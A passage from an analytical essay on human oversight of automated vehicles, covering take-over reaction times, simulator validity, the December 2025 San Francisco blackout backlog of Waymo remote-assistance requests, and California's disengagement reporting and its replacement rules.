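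Some real supervisors respond much faster than the simulator average. Eriksson cites a 2015 report in which Google said its professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds to respond to failures on public roads, based on 272 events. However, safety-driver records have their own biases.

### Does the command still matter?

Taking control is often only the start of a correction. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of real drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of them,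 the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch to manual driving than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the lowest point came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

This is partly because a car closing in on another keeps doing so until the brakes have slowed it enough, and a smaller margin isn't necessarily dangerous. But a simulation that ends when a human takes over would record a success even though, in most of these cases, the worst moment was still to come. Timing drivers from system logs can also mislead. In 65.6 per cent of take-overs with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off, so a log that starts at the switch-off would make drivers look slower than they were.

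Drivers take longer to regain full control than to make their first response. A conference paper on vehicle safety by Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car, and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. The average take-over time can still be under three seconds because take-over studies stop timing at the first brake or steering input. That first input can be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which people under time pressure or mental strain responded fast but braked or steered too hard.

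A remote command can also take effect and make things worse. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, a Tesla stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote operator then drove it up a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. The damage was probably small, but a model that assumes every human intervention solves the problem leaves out such cases.

### Absolute and relative validity

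Almost all of the take-over times come from driving simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. How far such results apply to roads depends on how they are used. Eriksson sets out the standard distinction between absolute validity, where an effect measured in the simulator is the same size as on the road, and relative validity, where the effect has the same direction or relative size.

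Suppose that supervisors in a simulator respond to a spoken alert in 2 seconds and a flashing icon in 3, but in real work they take 3 seconds and 4.5. The simulator has relative validity, because the spoken alert is faster in both settings and by the same ratio, but it lacks absolute validity, because the simulated times are a third too short. If the robot waits only 4 seconds for a response, both alerts are fast enough in the simulator, but the icon is too slow in real work.

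A team choosing between two designs needs only relative validity, but a claim that oversight works 97 per cent of the time needs absolute validity, which is harder to get.

Driving simulators only sometimes reproduce how people drive on real roads. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 direct comparisons with real driving, mostly on measures such as speed, lane position and errors. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies and produced invalid results in a third. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid.

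Results can also be consistent across two simulators without predicting performance on the road. In *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, 30 experienced drivers drove in two different simulators and took a road test with an expert assessor. Their results in the two simulators matched closely but had little relation to the assessor's ratings of their driving on the road.

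Eriksson made one of the few direct comparisons of take-overs on the road and in a simulator. Twelve drivers used a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways and received the same kind of spoken and visual requests to take back control as drivers in a simulator. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton later published the study, reporting that drivers generally took back control faster on the road and that times in the two settings correlated strongly. The faster times on the road count against the idea that simulators always overstate human performance.

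The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Eriksson sorted each set of times in ascending order before comparing them, and any two lists sorted that way will rise together. This can show whether the two distributions have a similar shape, but not whether a person who is quick in the simulator is also quick on the road. The drivers also received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, with a safety driver in the passenger seat, so the comparison doesn't show how a supervisor would respond after an uneventful month.

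### Working the chain

The effect of all this on a quoted success rate is easy to calculate with illustrative numbers. Suppose the delivery robot detects 96 per cent of the situations in which it should ask for help. If the simulation assumes perfect people and connections, oversight succeeds 96 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 95 per cent of alerts reach a supervisor, that 80 per cent of decisions are correct and in time, and that 98 per cent of commands take effect. The result is

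0.96 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 0.72

so oversight succeeds about 72 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would raise this only to about 74 per cent. Raising the share of good decisions from 80 to 90 per cent would bring it to about 80 per cent, but a team whose simulator has perfect supervisors would see no benefit from that and would go on improving the sensors.

If the company measured each link separately, and not just on cases that had got past the earlier links, the overall success rate depends on how much the failures overlap. The four failure rates add up to 31 per cent, so if no two failures coincide, oversight succeeds 69 per cent of the time. If they coincide as much as possible, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, because a bad decision does no extra harm when the robot never detected the problem. Dependence between the links can therefore make oversight slightly more reliable.

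A backup is less useful when it tends to fail in the same cases as the main safeguard. If two supervisors each miss 20 per cent of problems for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent of problems will get past both. If the same misleading camera picture fools them, they may both miss the same 20 per cent. In Tempe the operator was the backup for the software, and the software's failure to predict the woman's path also delayed the alert that might have made the operator look up.

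The decision rate may also be lower for rare requests than for everyday ones. If supervisors get only 60 per cent right at police cordons, the whole chain works about 54 per cent of the time there, even if the other links work as well as before. A sudden rush of requests can overload supervisors and lower the rate further.

### Can a simulator measure trained operators?

The evidence above counts against using simulated supervisors, and against careless experiments with real ones, but it doesn't rule out testing people who supervise robots in a simulator. Airlines regularly test their pilots this way, and regulators accept the results.

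A remote supervisor may be easier to test than a pilot or a driver. The job consists of looking at a screen and pressing buttons, so a simulator can reproduce the workplace almost exactly, including the connection delay. For the results to be informative, the participants should be the people who will do the job, with their usual training and their usual number of robots. The tester should introduce the important event without warning after a long uneventful stretch, and count each person's first response separately from later ones. The tester should also score where the robot ended up, include everyone who failed to respond, and report the slow response times as well as the average. Someone then has to compare at least some of the results with what the same people do at work.

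These conditions remove much of the speed that makes simulation attractive. Simulated supervisors do not get bored, so a tester can run them through a thousand cordons in an afternoon. Tests of real supervisors must keep the events rare, because they partly measure how people respond to something they seldom see. To estimate an 80 per cent success rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, a company needs about 250 independent events. At one event per shift, a team of 20 would need more than twelve shifts each, and by then they will have learned to expect the events.

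Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended training operators in general strategies instead of specific responses. Similarly, French investigators found that the crew of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings failed, had never trained for that failure at high altitude.

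## What happened when a robotaxi fleet asked for help all at once?

Even a supervisor who answers quickly and correctly is of little use to a vehicle waiting behind a hundred others. This problem arose in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had hundreds of robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the streets.

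Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to answer a question or confirm its plan. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants don't drive the car, and the software can reject their advice. But a car that has asked for confirmation waits until it gets an answer.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first detailed account of the outage, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The spike created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

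### The afternoon and evening

Most of the known times come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
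|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline | SFMTA |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
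| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

Waymo and the city describe the early afternoon differently. Waymo reports no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a March 2026 hearing that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Both could be right, since a single car can block a street even when there is no backlog of requests for help. But dispatchers were phoning Waymo about two hours before the time Waymo gives for the surge.

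The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest two hours came after the service was suspended, with cars still on the streets.

### What the figures count

At the March hearing before a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors, officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages. Waymo's filing lists 1,593. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help, and that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers.

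A summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, misreports this figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they averaged almost two stoppages each. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, correctly points out that the count also leaves out shorter stops, which can cause long queues when the lights are out.

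SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. That is just under 4 per cent of the 1,593 stoppages, which fits Waymo's statement that the car drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of them. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

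The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymo cars hindered its work, all listed in the table. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked buses or trams in seven incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. The city acknowledges that it cannot cleanly separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout. It also thinks its counts are too low, because staff were busy with the emergency.

### How a backlog grows

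Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 4,000 cars on the road and staff who can clear 70 requests a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks for help once every 200 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, which the staff handle easily. During a power outage, each car asks about once every 33 minutes, so 120 requests arrive each minute, 50 more than the staff can clear.

If λ is the number of requests that arrive per minute and μ the number that the staff can clear, then after t minutes of overload

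backlog = (λ − μ)t

wait for a new request = (λ − μ)t / μ

After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting. At 70 requests a minute, the staff will take about 21 minutes to reach a new request. Even if demand then fell back to normal, they would need another half an hour to clear the queue.

The real numbers were probably much smaller. If Waymo's cars crossed all 7,000 dark signals between noon and the suspension, they crossed about 20 a minute on average. Even if they had asked for help at every crossing, requests would have stayed far below 120 a minute, except perhaps in a short peak. Waymo's assistants may therefore have been able to clear far fewer than 70 a minute. The growth would also slow in practice, because a waiting car sends no new requests.

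The threshold matters more than the exact numbers. A lasting backlog forms only when requests exceed 70 a minute, and it then grows until the surge ends. In the same blackout, a fleet of 2,300 cars would send 69 requests a minute and have little trouble. Waymo's lawyer said in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that the company had adopted its confirmation rule early in its deployment and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. That record was weak evidence that the rule would work for a bigger fleet in a bigger outage.

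The blackout may also have slowed the assistants down. Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who, two days after the outage, blamed some of the delay on its effect on "local connectivity". In its later filing, Waymo mentions only the volume of requests. If bad connections had cut the number of requests the staff in the example could handle from 70 to 50 a minute, the wait after half an hour would have doubled to 42 minutes.

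### Why testing one car at a time misses this

Each request was a sensible safeguard, since a car that is unsure whether it can safely cross a junction should ask someone. The trouble arose because one cause made many cars ask at the same time.

A simulation that treats the cars as independent will almost never produce such a surge. If 4,000 cars together send an average of 20 requests a minute, independently of one another, the number in a given minute has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A minute with 70 requests would be eleven standard deviations above the average, too rare to expect even once in the age of the universe. In a real city, a large power cut is enough to cause one, because it affects many cars at once.

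Testing a single car is even less informative. A script might darken a traffic light, make the car ask for confirmation, and have the simulated assistant answer after five seconds. The car might cross safely in all one million runs. But in a fleet, the delay depends on how many other cars are asking for help, and the script contains no other cars. Adding more junctions or heavier rain would not change that.

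Setting the delay to 21 minutes would help only a tester who already suspected such delays.

A test of one car also leaves out how stopped cars affect each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. He points out that assistants may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. A photograph in the taxi workers' filing shows at least ten Waymo cars lined up before a junction with a stop sign and no traffic light.

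None of this is beyond simulation. A crude model with many cars, a limited staff and one blackout would show the backlog.

Tesla told the CPUC that its cars in the city, which have a driver behind the wheel, kept running without interruption. Putting a driver in every car is expensive, but the number of supervisors then grows with the number of cars, so no car has to wait for help.

### The hotline

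If a Waymo car is in the way, emergency workers can call a hotline for first responders. On 20 December this backup was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that someone waited 53 minutes on hold, but according to the city's filing, a staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, "most of that time on hold".

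The dispatchers had little time to spare, because they received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls were up by 58 per cent. The blackout had caused more emergencies and more stuck cars at the same time, which made the hotline hardest to reach just when the city most needed it.

Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives himself and, according to Carroll, got through almost immediately. That helped that night, but dispatchers can't rely on the mayor to call Waymo about every blocked street.

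The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. So the company had at least six months' warning that the hotline could fail, even if the backlog of confirmation requests was new to it.

At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds that he said state law requires. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, admitted that "we did not perform well in that regard". He said the company now always keeps a line of communication open during large events. According to SFCTA, Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

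### Whose failure was it?

In a Fortune report, Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who warned about heavy tails, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. The queue example supports him on the timing. If the company had ended the surge after ten minutes instead of thirty, 500 cars would have been waiting instead of 1,500, and the longest wait would have been about seven minutes.

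Cooper told the hearing that Waymo did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. The company suspended service around the time it became clear that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

Software and management are less separate than Koopman's distinction suggests, because the software determines when a car asks for help and where it waits. A car that pulls over to wait inconveniences its passengers, but one that waits in a traffic lane also holds up everyone behind it. If Waymo's cars had waited at the kerb, the same backlog would have done much less harm. Smith has long argued that the industry's standard should set a minimum for the safe state a car must reach when it cannot continue.

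Smith also suspects that the industry more widely has trouble sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Poor queue management can make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by driverless cars. They want local officials to take part because they often have the least power despite knowing the most.

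San Francisco wants the state to make such planning compulsory. In its filing, the city asks for emergency plans scaled to each company's fleet, and for exercises with city agencies to test them, some on real roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

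Waymo told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its new rules. It argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already identified improvements. The 7,000 crossings support the claim about dark signals. But a success rate per crossing doesn't measure how long the other cars blocked the road, which was the city's main complaint.

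### What Waymo changed and what it has kept private

Waymo told the CPUC about two technical changes. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) quotes Waymo product director Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

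In the queue example, this would prevent the backlog if it eliminated just over 40 per cent of the requests. But assistants would check fewer crossings. How much that matters depends on how often they used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they corrected one request in 200, dropping 2,000 requests would let ten mistakes through.

Both changes also deal only with dark traffic signals. Koopman, the city and the taxi workers all worry about an earthquake, in which the cars would face different problems, such as judging whether a damaged street is passable.

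Waymo has not published how many confirmation requests the cars sent, how long the assistants took to answer, how many cars were stuck waiting at dark signals, or how long the stoppages lasted. In January its lawyer claimed that even the total number of stoppages was a trade secret, though the company released that figure three weeks later. At the hearing in March, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Two weeks earlier, the company had published worldwide figures of about 70 assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The number of assistants on duty during the blackout is still unknown.

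It is also not public whether Waymo had ever simulated a citywide outage with a realistic number of assistants. Its blog post and filing mention no such test. The blackout therefore does not prove that a particular simulation gave the wrong answer. Waymo may never have run such a simulation, or it may have foreseen the risk and accepted it.

### Later incidents and the federal response

Two later incidents in San Francisco strained the fleet again, but neither involved a power cut, so neither tested the fix for dark signals. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This was another failure with a common cause, and the date of the fireworks was known in advance.

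On 18 November, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. This response was closer to what Koopman had recommended, although a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

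Federal officials had also taken up the problem by then. In March, US senator Edward Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the companies' remote assistance, calling the industry "deeply opaque about its reliance on human operators". In July, NHTSA said it had found a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In its letter to developers, NHTSA said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", told the companies to focus on a solution immediately, and promised meetings by the end of the month.

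Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency is also working on safety requirements based on "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Tests of individual vehicles could check whether a car recognises a fire engine and gets out of its way, but they would probably not catch a repeat of what happened in the blackout. All 829 cars could pass a test on dark traffic signals in which an assistant always answers promptly, and the fleet could still block an ambulance when too many cars ask for help at once.

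## What can disengagement reports show?

The blackout tested one fleet's oversight on a single day. For ordinary days, the main public record comes from California, which since 2014 has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver, who supervises from behind the wheel, switches off automated driving during a test. The reports are rare evidence of how often people correct these systems in real traffic.

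### What companies had to report

Until 2026, the California Code of Regulations rule *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* applied to every company with a testing permit. Switching off autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. For test cars with nobody inside to take over, it counted if someone's safety required switching the technology off.

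Each company had to send California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of its test mileage and disengagements. For each disengagement, it had to give the type of road, a plain description of the cause and who started it. The DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), gave four options for who started it: the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger.

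The reports exclude simulation, private roads such as test tracks, driving in other states, and commercial service under a deployment permit, so they omit most of Waymo's driving. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 150 million of them around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Its test mileage in California for the latest reporting year was 3.3 million. The robotaxi stoppages during the blackout would not appear in the reports, because those cars were in commercial service.

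Companies drove over 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). The previous year's total was 4,498,066 (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025), but the year before that it was above 9 million. Three companies drove about half of the latest total. The figures below come from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a campaign group's summary of the DMV data.

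| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance alone does not explain these differences. With only 20 events, Zoox's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 39,000 miles to one in 99,000, but even one in 39,000 is much less frequent than Waymo's range of about one in 17,000 to one in 22,000. This does not show that Zoox's cars are better, because the companies may not have counted the same things.

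### Who acted first?

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation analysis of disengagement reports, found that drivers started 89 per cent of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 84 per cent of the 6,562 in 2023. Apple, which was still testing cars then, filed 73 per cent of the reports in 2022 and 49 per cent in 2023, so these shares describe Apple's test programme more than the industry.

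Unless it was a false alarm, a disengagement started by the system shows that it detected a problem and alerted someone, which are the first steps of oversight. A disengagement started by the driver is harder to interpret. The system may have failed to detect that it had reached its limit, it may have been about to react, or nothing may have been wrong. Khan and colleagues note that many drivers took over out of caution, because they had been instructed to do so whenever they had any doubt.

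The difference matters a great deal once the driver's seat is empty, because a car that misses its own limit won't ask for help.

The reports allow a rough calculation of how often test systems detected their limits. Let s be the number of disengagements that the system started, d the number that the driver started, and q the share of the driver's takeovers in which the system really had missed a problem. The system's detection rate is then

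s / (s + qd)

In 2022, the systems disengaged themselves 937 times and drivers took over 7,279 times. If every takeover corrected a problem the system had missed, the systems detected only 11 per cent of the problems. If one takeover in ten did, they detected 56 per cent. For a detection rate of 99 per cent, no more than about nine takeovers could have corrected a missed problem.

That last figure is a useful but rough check on any simulation that assumes near-perfect detection. It is rough because the calculation counts all the system's own alarms as correct and leaves out problems that neither the system nor the driver noticed. The figure also describes software in development, and a company would presumably improve the software before removing the driver.

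The reports contain very little about remote supervision. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of California data from 2014 to 2018, in which a remote operator started two of 5,731 disengagements.

### Would a scripted list have contained the causes?

Khan and colleagues also classified the causes of the disengagements. Companies describe causes in their own words, but they reuse wording so often that the 8,216 reports for 2022 contain only 238 distinct descriptions, and the 6,562 for 2023 only 304. The researchers read each description, assigned it to one of 38 causes in seven categories, and counted how many reports used it. The table combines both years and omits the few reports whose cause was unknown.

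| Category | Example of a cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Misjudging what another road user will do | 24% |
| Planning | Failing to give way | 21% |
| System | Hardware or software fault | 17% |
| Perception | Detecting an object inaccurately | 17% |
| Control | Not keeping to the lane | 11% |
| Localisation | Map that doesn't match the road | 9% |
| Outside the system | Another driver's illegal manoeuvre | 1% |

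These categories mostly describe what the software did badly. The companies' brief notes seldom reveal root causes. Their shares also shift a lot with the mix of companies. Failure to give way fell from 12 per cent of reports in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2023, and the whole industry is unlikely to have solved that problem in a year.

The researchers matched some of the 2022 descriptions to 12 kinds of traffic situations. All 12 appear in an older federal list of 36 situations that precede crashes between human-driven vehicles. Scripts based on that list would have included all 12, which counts against the idea that scripted lists miss most of what happens on the road. However, only a few descriptions had enough detail to classify, and the researchers sorted them into the older list's own categories. The lane-change category covers both a car that cuts in and a bus that merges, and a system could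 handle the first but fail at the second.

The causes of disengagements are also harder to script than the situations in which they occur. A tester can make a simulated car cut in, but whether the software misjudges the car depends on how it moves. If simulated drivers follow simpler rules than real ones, prediction failures, the largest category, may be rarer in simulation than on the road, even when the scenario list includes the right situation.

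Hardly any of the 38 causes concern governance. The closest is a small category for problems with the operational design domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work). None involves an absent supervisor or conflicting instructions, partly because a test car with a driver inside rarely needs anyone else's permission.

The Good-Turing estimate is little help in working out what is missing. It relies on identifying distinct events, but companies give their safety drivers prompts for writing the descriptions, so new wording may reflect a new prompt rather than a new kind of event. Bosch, which first reported in 2023, supplied 45 per cent of that year's distinct descriptions.

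The study also shows, on a small scale, how repetition inflates a score. Khan and colleagues gave a language model examples from 2022 and asked it to classify the 2023 reports. The model agreed with the human classification for 95 per cent of all reports, but when each distinct description counted only once, the figure was 74 to 78 per cent, depending on how many examples the model had received. The common descriptions were easy to classify, and each counted many times in the higher figure. An easy script inflates a simulation score in the same way when the simulator runs it repeatedly.

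### What does a low rate mean?

A company can report few disengagements because its system is good or because its drivers seldom intervene. Suppose that per 100,000 miles a system makes h dangerous errors without noticing, that the driver catches a share a of them, and that the driver also takes over c times when nothing is wrong. Leaving aside the disengagements that the system starts, the company reports

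r = ha + c

Suppose two companies' systems each make ten such errors. At the first, alert and cautious drivers catch nine of them and take over 11 times unnecessarily, so the company reports 20 disengagements, or one every 5,000 miles. At the second, passive drivers catch five and take over once unnecessarily, so it reports six, or one every 16,700 miles. The second company's rate looks more than three times as good, although its drivers miss five dangerous errors rather than one. Distracted drivers, like the operator in Tempe, would improve a company's rate by taking over less often, until there was a crash.

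The companies have long disliked the metric, and Claims Journal collected their objections in 2020. Waymo said it offered no relevant insight into what its system could do, and Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, objected that judging companies by the rate puts pressure on the drivers. This complaint is the most serious, because such pressure would lower both a and c, making the figure look better as supervision got worse.

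Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomy, found some of the objections valid and others "disingenuous", since the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. They could have made the data more useful by writing better descriptions. Two companies in the 2014 to 2018 analysis described every human takeover only as "operator takeover". The analysts dropped those companies' reports, which covered about 147,000 of the almost 160,000 disengagements.

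Companies also define disengagements differently, because each has to decide for itself what counts as one, as The Robot Report notes. According to Robohub, in one early set of reports Cruise left out the unplanned disengagements it should have included and listed mostly planned ones, which did not belong there.

Disengagement rates also depend on the roads, because drivers intervene more often in congested cities than on motorways. According to Khan and colleagues, the share of disengagements on city streets fell from about 60 per cent in 2022 to 24 per cent in 2023. Commercial success can make a company's figures look worse. Once its cars enter service in an area, the reports no longer include that driving, and the remaining tests may mostly involve new software, new vehicles and unfamiliar streets.

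Consumer Watchdog uses the data to argue that Nuro's technology is not ready for the robotaxi service that Uber plans with it. The group treats an average as a maximum when it claims that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements came at random, a Nuro car would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 700 miles without one. But the group also notes that Nuro's average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Comparing a company with itself avoids some of the differences in how companies define a disengagement. Harder routes or a new vehicle could explain the fall. Nuro could say whether they do, but outsiders would not have known to ask without the reports.

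### Simulation inside the road data

Some of these field data already depend on simulation. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, and disregards the disengagement if nothing bad would have followed. Waymo's 2020 safety paper also used this kind of simulation.

The old rule could be read to allow this filtering, because it counted a driver's takeover only when safe operation required it. Filtering is also a sensible way to account for cautious drivers. Without it, a company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would look worse for being careful.

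A counterfactual simulation of a disengagement has to reconstruct the scene at the moment the driver took over, including the position and speed of everyone nearby, and then let the driving software continue. After the takeover, the other people in the recording were responding to a car under human control, so the simulator needs a model of how they would have responded to the software. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as bad.

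Small assumptions can change whether a simulated disengagement ends in a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary cyclist 20 metres ahead when the safety driver brakes. In the simulation, the software brakes instead, and the car needs 10 metres to stop at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the software starts to brake after 0.8 seconds, the car stops 2 metres short of the cyclist. If it starts after 1.2 seconds, the car hits him at about 4.5 metres per second. If the simulated cyclist jumps out of the way, the car misses him in both cases, and the disengagement may disappear from the record.

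Nobody can check an individual result, because the driver took over and we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The company can only test the model on other events, such as near misses in which nobody intervened, and hope that it is also accurate for the cases that worried a driver enough to take over.

The choice of which outcomes count as bad is especially important for governance. Suppose a safety driver stops a test car from driving under police tape. If the simulation checks only for collisions, it will probably show the car entering the closed street without hitting anything. The company could then discard the intervention, even though it kept the car from entering a street it had no authority to enter.

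Filtering could also change the rates greatly. If Waymo still filtered its 2025 reports and left out nine in ten takeovers based on simulation, its drivers took over about every 1,900 miles instead of every 19,000. Readers would need to know what each company left out to compare Waymo with Zoox.

### What California changed

California has now abolished the disengagement report. The California DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, and the industry objected to any expansion of disengagement reporting. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, accepted the companies' recommendation to drop the requirement. Its later *Final Statement of Reasons* explained that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The same document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, which is broader than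 the rule's wording. Given this discrepancy, it is not surprising that companies also disagreed about what to report.

The California DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

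The closest successor to the disengagement report is a monthly list of system failures during tests with a safety driver. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines these failures as malfunctions that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is degraded. Companies must report every time the test driver took over because of such a failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened, so they cannot use a simulation to leave a takeover out of the record.

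However, the new list has no field for who acted first, and it excludes takeovers that were not prompted by a malfunction. Suppose a test car's sensors and software are working normally, but the car misreads a police officer's wave and the driver stops it. The company could reasonably argue that nothing malfunctioned. The regulator may therefore no longer hear about some of the most informative disengagements, in which a person noticed a limit that the system had missed.

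Another new report covers immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops and needs help to move again. It applies to commercial service as well as testing, so it fills part of the largest gap in the old data. For a driverless test car, the company must state how long the car stood still, whether a remote assistant tried to move it, what moved it, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. The company must also report whether several of its cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another. A regulator with such records from the blackout could have measured how long the robotaxis blocked the streets.

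Even so, the immobilisation report won't give a success rate for remote assistance, because companies don't have to report how many requests their cars send or how many the assistants resolve quickly. It may also miss many of the stops that mattered in the blackout, since companies have to record how long a car stood before a person drove it, and most of the cars that stopped eventually drove on by themselves.

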